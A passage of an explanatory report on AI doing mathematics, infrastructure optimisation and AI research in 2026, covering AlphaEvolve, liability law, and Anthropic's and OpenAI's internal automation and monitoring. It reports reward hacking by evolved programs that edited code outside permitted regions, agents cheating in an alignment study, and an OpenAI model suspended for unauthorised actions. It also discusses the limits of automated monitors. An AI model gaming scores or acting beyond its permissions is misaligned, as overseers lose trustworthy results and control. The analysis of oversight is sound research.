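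A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per conjecture solved. Luck also played a part, as Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts but another in only one of three.

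Epoch AI's test probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because Astra had to find and formalise each proof within the budget. It could easily have run out of money before it finished formalising a correct argument that relied on a theorem missing from Lean's library. The test also covers only the kinds of problem that interested Erdős and Bloom.

OpenAI's October release contained solutions to many more of the 68 problems than Astra had solved, which suggests that the unreleased model is much stronger. OpenAI has not said how much computing it spent on each problem, so it is unclear how much stronger. Epoch AI has published its code and the formal statements, so outsiders could run the same test on the new model once OpenAI gives them access.

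## AlphaEvolve: algorithms put to work in Google's infrastructure

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, has produced several algorithms used in Google's data centres. One had already been helping to assign work to Google's computers for more than a year when the company announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Mathematicians can check OpenAI's published proofs without running its model, but outsiders can't check these algorithms because only Google has the machines and the measurements.

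### How AlphaEvolve searches for a program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain what a user has to supply: a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program must be complete but can be crude, and special comments mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator is usually a Python function and may return several scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

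1. It picks a program from its database, adds some other programs for inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt along with their scores.
2. Google's Gemini models propose edits. A fast model writes many candidates, and a more capable one contributes fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each edited program, usually on easy tests first, so that bad candidates don't use up time on the expensive ones.
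4. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of good programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

A search may take thousands of candidate programs, and evaluating one can use about 100 hours of computing spread over many machines. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models only the original program each time, instead of programs accumulated during the search, the results were worse on both mathematical tasks they tried.

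People still decide what to score, which is the most important choice. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Setting up a problem typically took no more than a few hours, but they found that the choice of evaluator was critical to the system's performance.

### What Google has deployed

The white paper by Novikov and colleagues describes the first three improvements below. The fourth comes from *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update Google DeepMind published a year later.

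| Improvement | Google's figure | Google's account of the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for placing jobs on machines | Recovers 0.7% of worldwide computing resources on average | Simulation of past workloads, a test on unseen recent ones, then measurements across all data centres |
| Method of dividing up matrix multiplications | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | Running times on Google's own chips, including for inputs not used in the search |
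| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | None given | Chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly |
| Rule for merging files in the Spanner database | 20% less write amplification | None given |

All these figures come from Google, and no outside audit of them appears to be public. An auditor would need detailed records of Google's workloads. By contrast, Google has posted AlphaEvolve's new matrix-multiplication algorithms online, where anyone can verify them.

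Outsiders can at least check whether the figures for matrix multiplication are consistent with each other. AlphaEvolve reportedly made a kernel, a small program that runs on an accelerator chip, 23% faster. The kernel would then finish in 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its original time, a saving of 19%. If this reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must previously have taken about 5% of it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that either figure is right. Google's accounts differ on how much engineering work the search saved. Novikov and colleagues say it replaced several months of effort with days, while Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the original announcement, says it replaced weeks of effort.

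The circuit is the least impressive of the four. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. The 2026 update quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, on a "counterintuitive" circuit design by AlphaEvolve in the next generation of TPUs. It doesn't quantify the benefit or specify whether this is the same circuit.

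Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage for each unit of data a user saves. If Spanner used to write 10 bytes for every byte saved, it would now write 8. The extra writing happens because the database stores new data in batches and later merges them, which copies the data again. Merging less often reduces writing but usually slows reading, because the database has more files to search. Google doesn't report the effect on reading speed.

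### One job and three machines

Google's data centres run on Borg, a system that decides which machine should run each job. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is then stranded because no new job fits. AlphaEvolve's rule tries to prevent this by giving each available machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processing power the job needs divided by the amount free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. The first two terms penalise machines on which the job would take a large share of what is free. The sum m/c + c/m is 2 when the two ratios are equal and grows as they diverge, so it penalises machines on which the job would take a much larger share of one free resource than of the other.

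Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 core, 48 GB |
| C | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 48 GB |

Machine C has the highest score and gets the job, unless Borg's other objectives outweigh the rule. Machine B scores lowest because the job would leave it with 48 GB of memory and only one core, a combination that few jobs could use.

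The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already determined can run the job. A bad version might waste capacity, but it couldn't put a job on a machine that was too small. The rule is seven lines of code that engineers can read. Novikov and colleagues say Google preferred it to a system based on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, partly because it was easier to understand and debug. It also performed better than that system.

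### When the evaluator leaves out a goal

An evaluator whose code has no errors can still reward a harmful rule. Suppose a group of machines has 100 processors and every job takes an hour. Each hour, one team submits 100 jobs that need one processor each. Another team has one job that needs 40. The evaluator counts the jobs finished per hour, so a rule that never runs the larger job gets the highest score.

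The scheduler scores 61 if it runs the large job with 60 small ones beside it, and 100 if it leaves the large job waiting and runs all 100 small ones. A search would therefore favour a rule that always runs the smallest jobs first, and the second team's job would never run. Both schedules keep every processor busy, so measuring wasted capacity wouldn't reveal the problem. A limit on waiting time would reveal it, but only if whoever writes the evaluator thinks to include one.

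Google's published rule can't cause this particular unfairness, because it is used to pick a machine for a given job, not to set the order of jobs. But customers can't tell from a 0.7% average gain whether some kinds of job now run more slowly.

In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 design rules for accepting or rejecting requests to a processor with limited capacity, then tested the rules on traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Rules designed to maximize the average gain over first-come, first-served achieved a gain of 29.8%. However, they did worse than first-come, first-served on 7.5% of request streams, and the loss averaged 9.2% in the worst 5% of streams. The rules rejected low-value requests to save capacity for higher-value ones, which never arrived in short streams.

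Adding harder examples to the tests didn't solve the problem. Rules from two such methods still did worse on 7.4% and 10.4% of streams. Karimi and colleagues got better results by optimizing the average result, relative to first-come, first-served, in the worst 5% of streams. The new rules did worse on fewer than 0.01% of streams, but their average gain was only 12.3%. Results under the original objective varied widely across its five runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. A person, not an evaluator, still has to decide whether a larger average gain justifies worse service for a few users.

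A program may also fit the evaluator's examples too closely, which testing on new data can reveal. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used private tests to rescore programs that four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve had written for competition problems. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. Google guarded against this by testing its scheduling rule on workloads the search hadn't used. But if the test uses the same score as the search, it can't reveal a goal the score leaves out.

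### Programs that cheated

Some evolved programs get high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a Google study, calls this a frequent failure. The study covered 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One user reported that the system had created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". The AlphaEvolve team had already added an agent that looks for known loopholes before a run begins, but new ones kept appearing. Users coped by running short experiments, inspecting the results, fixing the evaluator and starting again.

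*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two cases in which programs evolved with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, got high scores in ways the researchers hadn't intended. The programs were supposed to choose which parts of a text a language model should keep in its working memory when space is short. In two of four early runs, the winning programs kept everything, so they scored 95.6, the same as a model with no memory limit. The evaluator didn't check how much they kept, and the researchers added that check. In a later run, a program got a high score by altering code outside the area marked for changes, because OpenEvolve doesn't enforce those markers when it applies edits. The researchers discarded that result and reported an earlier program instead.

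One undetected cheat can spoil a whole search, because a program with an inflated score becomes the parent of many others. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard in which another agent reads each program that passes the evaluator and removes suspected cheats from the pool of parents, though that agent can also make mistakes.

Simulators also have loopholes. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, point out that a candidate that scores well in a simulator may break requirements or cost more in real use. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, recommends using simulations to filter candidates, not to replace real tests. Google did this with the scheduling rule, simulating it first and later measuring it in its data centres. The measurements matched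 the simulator's predictions, so the 0.7% is unlikely to come from a simulator loophole.

### Who approves a change, and who can undo it

Google's accounts describe the tests in more detail than the decisions to deploy. Novikov and colleagues report that the new scheduling rule outperformed the old one and that "we rolled out" the rule to all of Google's machines. They don't say who gave final approval or what result would have led Google to withdraw the rule.

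Engineers could restore the old scheduling formula by replacing a few lines of code, probably within hours, although jobs already on badly chosen machines might have to finish there or move. Google could also go back to the old way of dividing matrix multiplications before its next training run. The new method changes only how the chip splits up the calculation, so a poor version would mainly waste time. Restoring Spanner's old merging rule would change only future merges. Files already merged under the new rule would stay as they were until the database next rewrote them.

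Nobody can edit a circuit after manufacture. The maker can work around a fault in software, disable the faulty part or replace the chip, and any of these may be expensive. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly because a table in the chip had missing entries. Intel took a charge of $475 million, largely to replace the processors. People designed that circuit, but a machine-designed one with a similar fault would be just as hard to recall.

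Google describes stricter checks for the circuit than for the scheduling rule, which is appropriate. A proposed circuit must pass verification that it still does what the original did, and TPU designers checked AlphaEvolve's change. In another project, AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speedup in part of the code that runs language models on graphics processors. The team tested every change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues don't say that Google deployed this code.

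Being able to reverse a change helps only if someone notices the harm. Google's engineers can compare performance before and after a change, but a cloud customer with a slow job sees only the delay. During the scheduling rule's first year, customers could not have asked whether AlphaEvolve was responsible, because Google had not yet announced it. The harm may also become harder to trace as changes accumulate. By 2026, Google called AlphaEvolve a core component of its infrastructure, and other software may by then depend on how an evolved rule behaves.

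### Improvements in other companies' products

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve DeepConsensus, its model for correcting errors in DNA sequencing. The 2026 update reports 30% fewer errors in detecting variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. In the update, Aaron Wenger, a senior director at PacBio, says the solution gives the company's sequencing instruments "meaningfully higher accuracy rates". His statement is some support from outside Google, but PacBio is a partner in the project and the update doesn't include the test data.

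A lower total can hide an increase in one kind of error. Suppose total errors fall from 1,000 to 700, but errors affecting one rare disease rise from 10 to 20. The average patient would benefit, but people with that disease would be worse off. Nothing suggests that this has happened with DeepConsensus. If it did, a patient would probably blame the doctor or the laboratory first and have no reason to suspect an algorithm two companies back in the supply chain.

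Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve through its cloud business, and customers supply their own evaluators. Google DeepMind reports that one customer, FM Logistic, improved its routing efficiency by 10.4% and saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. If a delivery company's evaluator counted only kilometres, the winning program might leave drivers too little time for rest breaks. The delivery company would be the obvious one to blame, since it chose the score and deployed the program.

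That division of responsibility becomes less clear when software also helps build the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, a guide for customers, explains how a coding assistant can configure an experiment, run it and add the best program to the customer's code. The assistant can also advise on building the evaluator. A customer who accepts all its suggestions may approve a score without understanding what it doesn't measure.

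The contract between the customer and Google largely determines how they share the cost of a failure. Cloud contracts commonly make customers responsible for the programs they run, disclaim any promise that the output will suit a particular purpose, and limit the provider's liability, often to about a year's fees. Under that limit, a customer who pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of the provider's mistake could recover only $100,000. PacBio may have negotiated different terms for its instruments. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, so a harmed patient or a cyclist hit by a lorry could still sue under the general law.

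### Three legal routes to compensation

The details vary by country, but someone harmed by a deployed algorithm can usually consider three kinds of claim besides breach of contract.

Negligence requires the injured person to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison: a precaution is required if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a company could test an evolved program for a particular fault for $50,000, and that the fault has a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage. The expected loss is

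0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000,

so by Hand's test the company should have paid for the test. Courts seldom have such exact figures. But the comparison shows why leaving an obvious goal out of an evaluator could be negligent, especially if adding it would have taken an afternoon.

An employer is also liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful itself. If an engineer carelessly approves a faulty program, anyone it injures can sue the company instead of the engineer. AlphaEvolve is not an employee, so this rule applies only if a person did something wrong.

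Under product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and the EU's 1985 directive left the question unclear. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Companies can't use contracts to avoid this liability.

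The revised directive also makes claims easier to prove. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

But the directive covers only some kinds of loss. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data they don't use professionally. Companies can't claim, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss or for damage to property used only for work. According to the preamble, "mere source code" is information and not a product. Cloud customers receive source code from AlphaEvolve, so if an evolved program caused harm, Google might argue that it hadn't supplied a defective product.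 An injured person could reply that AlphaEvolve itself is commercial software and that its defect led to the faulty program. No court has yet had the chance to settle this under the new rules.

### Is existing law enough?

One view is that existing law is enough, because a company always chooses to deploy an algorithm and a court doesn't need to decide who or what invented it. The opposing view is that automated discovery leaves some victims without a remedy. Four hypothetical cases give some support to each view.

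| Harm | Best claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry on a badly planned route hits a cyclist | Negligence by the driver or the delivery company | Usually modest, since the crash and the people involved are known |
| A DNA sequencer misses a variant and treatment starts late | Product liability against the instrument's maker, and perhaps the supplier of its software | Proving that earlier treatment would have helped |
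| A database fault destroys someone's family photographs | Product liability under the revised EU directive | Tracing the loss to a defect and putting a price on it |
| A scheduling rule delays a company's computing jobs | Breach of its cloud contract | Limits on compensation, and no sign that the rule was the cause |

The first three cases suggest that existing law is adequate, at least in the EU. The cyclist doesn't need to know that software planned the route, and the patient doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless. Makers of defective products may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would rarely cover an omitted goal, because someone could have measured it.

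The fourth case is the strongest evidence of a gap. A company whose jobs were delayed has only a financial loss, so it can't use the directive, and many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for such losses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. But the company would face most of the same difficulties if a human engineer had written the scheduling rule. Automated discovery widens the gap mainly by increasing the number of changes, each of which may cause a loss too small to justify a lawsuit.

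For customers who can't tell that an algorithm harmed them, a provenance record for each deployed improvement would help more than new liability rules, which would do little. The record would include the evaluator, the test results, the deployment date, who approved the change and a copy of the previous version. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* includes tracking accountability and liability among its aims for automated research. Companies would need to keep these records before anything goes wrong, because a court can't order them to disclose test results they never saved.

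## AI research done by AI inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AlphaEvolve, a system that runs on Gemini, helped build newer versions of Gemini by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models in most stages of building new ones. This is a form of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. Some of these models may never be released to the public. Both companies published figures on the practice in September 2026. In November, an outside group published an estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress.

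### How Anthropic measures Claude's share

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, on 17 September. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure was only 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

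The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. The table omits AL1 and AL2, which cover smaller amounts of help.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: no AI | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL3: collaborates | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4: leads | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5: fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Take no part |

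In August, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These levels don't correspond to King's. For example, a model that writes and tests a data-processing script from a one-line request is at AL4 for that task, but at level 1 on King's scale because it has completed one bounded task.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

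Anthropic's own models therefore gathered the evidence and made the ratings. A rater might see a message saying that Claude had fixed a program and choose AL4, although an engineer had rewritten half of the fix. Suppose that the true share of AL4 work was 15%, and that the rater recognised all of it but also promoted 13% of the other tasks. The index would then show

0.15 + 0.13 × 0.85 ≈ 26%.

The same error rate would have produced a figure of at least 13% in February, so it can't explain the whole rise if Anthropic rated both months the same way. People outside the company could test the ratings by examining a random sample of the tasks.

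Even an accurate index wouldn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude finished that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it did.

### OpenAI's research intern

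OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

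Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Both figures include unproductive work, such as an agent spending all night on a dead end. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures are hard to interpret, and that its researchers' access to more computing may partly explain why they run more experiments.

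Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an "intern" allows for human direction. Tasks of a few days are longer than those in the 4–8 hour group, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The count treats a one-line clarification the same as a rescue from a serious mistake. The classifier's results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably also among the hardest for people to check.

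OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks to study what its researchers delegate to agents. The list's six categories range from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This saves time, but the office hours may have helped staff notice when several projects had the same fault.

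### Automated researchers and 28 people

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, revealing private information and following instructions hidden in a document.

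For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. The agents shared their results so they could improve on one another's methods.

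Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for the fault in question. A score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that the method closed. If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. For a method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

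(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%.

A method had to improve on every benchmark, or its overall score was zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and tested the leading ones on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on that benchmark. The improvements generally held up in simulated conversations and on larger models too.

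The comparison with humans covered seven of the ten faults. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea, and submitted 30 in total. The study team implemented these ideas and scored them in the same way. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

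Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Choosing the best of roughly 150 automated methods also inflates the winner's score. If 150 methods all truly closed 40% of the gap, and random error had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest score would probably be about 53%. The scoring rule also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, and a researcher who could see which benchmark had failed to improve might have fixed the problem.

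A fairer test would give people the same feedback as the agents and a similar number of attempts, or compare people's ideas with the agents' first proposals. Chen and colleagues instead take the result to support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

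The team monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which it detected cheating. For example, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, or built training data to imitate the benchmark. The share of runs with undetected cheating is unknown.

The agents could also rely on a benchmark that measures the problem, which much alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks in the field are too vague to score and hard for people to supervise. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could then produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a company could wrongly conclude that its next model was safe.

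### The developer as its own examiner

The chemists who challenged the A-Lab could refit its X-ray patterns, and mathematicians can read OpenAI's proofs, but outsiders have much less to examine when an AI company does research internally. The developer owns the tool, chooses how to measure the result, checks it, benefits from it and builds the improvement into its next model.

Suppose an agent finds a training method that raises a model's score on an honesty test, another copy of the agent's own model approves the code, and the company uses the method in its next model. If the method actually taught the model to recognise test questions, the model will remain dishonest elsewhere, and it may then carry out and review the next round of research. In Chen and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 acted as both the researchers and the monitor that approved their code, although hidden benchmarks and separate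 evaluation made this kind of mistake less likely. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 develop training for an early version of Opus 4.8. The result came close to the released model on the ten faults, but they caution that this is not evidence about its overall alignment.

A company can have incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI contributes to its research. High automation figures help Anthropic market its product, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published them. But a high estimate of how much AI speeds up research could cross a threshold in its safety policy. Outsiders would therefore need the underlying data to know whether a figure was too high or too low.

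Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company announced its progress. OpenAI also wants the law to require developers to track their progress publicly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company.

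For now, automated monitors do most of the checking. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor examined every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of the most serious to people.

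If a person needed half an hour for each transcript, reading those 50 would take 25 hours a week. Reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or 1,250 people working full time. Anthropic therefore almost has to use software to select the cases, but people then depend on that software to flag the serious ones. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed violations. Anthropic could learn more by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor caught.

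Anthropic also disclosed that safety work used 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. Anthropic describes these figures as conservative because it classed work as capability research if it served both aims equally. Safety research often needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the percentages don't show how much staff effort went to safety.

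Developers have stopped their own systems. OpenAI suspended internal use of a long-running research model in 2026 after it took unauthorised actions, and later restored limited access. But restricting one model may not slow research much. In August OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of processors allocated to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the company assigned more processors to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

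### What is left for the code reviewer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared software) in May. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Human review then became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

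If total review time hadn't grown, a change that once received 40 minutes of review would now receive five. A reviewer can't follow every line of a complicated program in five minutes, but can still ask whether the company needs the change and whether the tests would catch a wrong version. The most valuable question may be which part of the system the change affects. An error in a chart's labels matters far less than one in an evaluator, a monitor or the permissions that limit an agent, so reviewers could spend most of their time on changes to those three.

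They could also read a random sample of everything else. Suppose reviewers closely examine 100 of a month's 5,000 routine changes and find serious faults in three. The best estimate is that 150 of the 5,000 are seriously faulty, although a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 30 to more than 400. If such an estimate were published, outsiders would learn more about the quality of the code from it than from the amount merged.

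AI can do some of the reviewing, but a second AI reviewer may add little if it resembles the first. If one reviewer misses 20% of faulty changes, adding a second with unrelated weaknesses would reduce the share that both miss to 4%, while adding a copy with the same weaknesses would leave it at 20%. Agents are also good at reproducing published work, although rerunning faulty code usually reproduces the faulty result. On CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

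An eightfold increase in code does not imply an equal increase in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, used several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because AI makes long programs easy to write. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

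### Has AI doubled the pace?

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. As late as September, Anthropic said it had seen no sustained doubling attributable to AI. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR then examined the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

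That review was part of a larger METR investigation between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR also concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

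The available estimates differ widely because they measure different things. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, attributes one estimate in the table to an Anthropic system card, which describes a model and its safety tests.

| Estimate | What it measures | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Speed-up reported with Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
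| 1.7 times | Speed-up reported with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, including unreleased models | METR, using Anthropic's index |
| About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) | Overall pace of improvement on well-defined tasks | METR's judgement |
| About 12 times | Staff members' own productivity with the best internal model | Informal polls of staff |

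METR regarded the staff polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for computing power or a colleague's decision. METR (2026) also found reasons to doubt its own survey on AI use, whose respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated the benefit.

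Part of the disagreement about the threshold is over how much of the faster pace is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to AI, with considerable uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of the increase would bring the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times.

That is less than a doubling. But applying the same 80% to METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6 times, so the figures don't establish whether AI alone had doubled the pace by October.

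The benchmark scores may also overstate the acceleration. They cover tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and METR says progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But METR also says its estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

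Outsiders would have struggled to make the estimate themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

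Readers can't fully check METR's findings either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

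Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a second group could still examine the same evidence in confidence.

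Anthropic changed its position five days after METR published its findings. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, although it calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also reflects Anthropic's expectations of later models. Outsiders can test Mythos 5.2, but they can't test a forecast about models that only Anthropic has seen or that don't exist yet.

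## Laws and agreements on outside checks of AI developers

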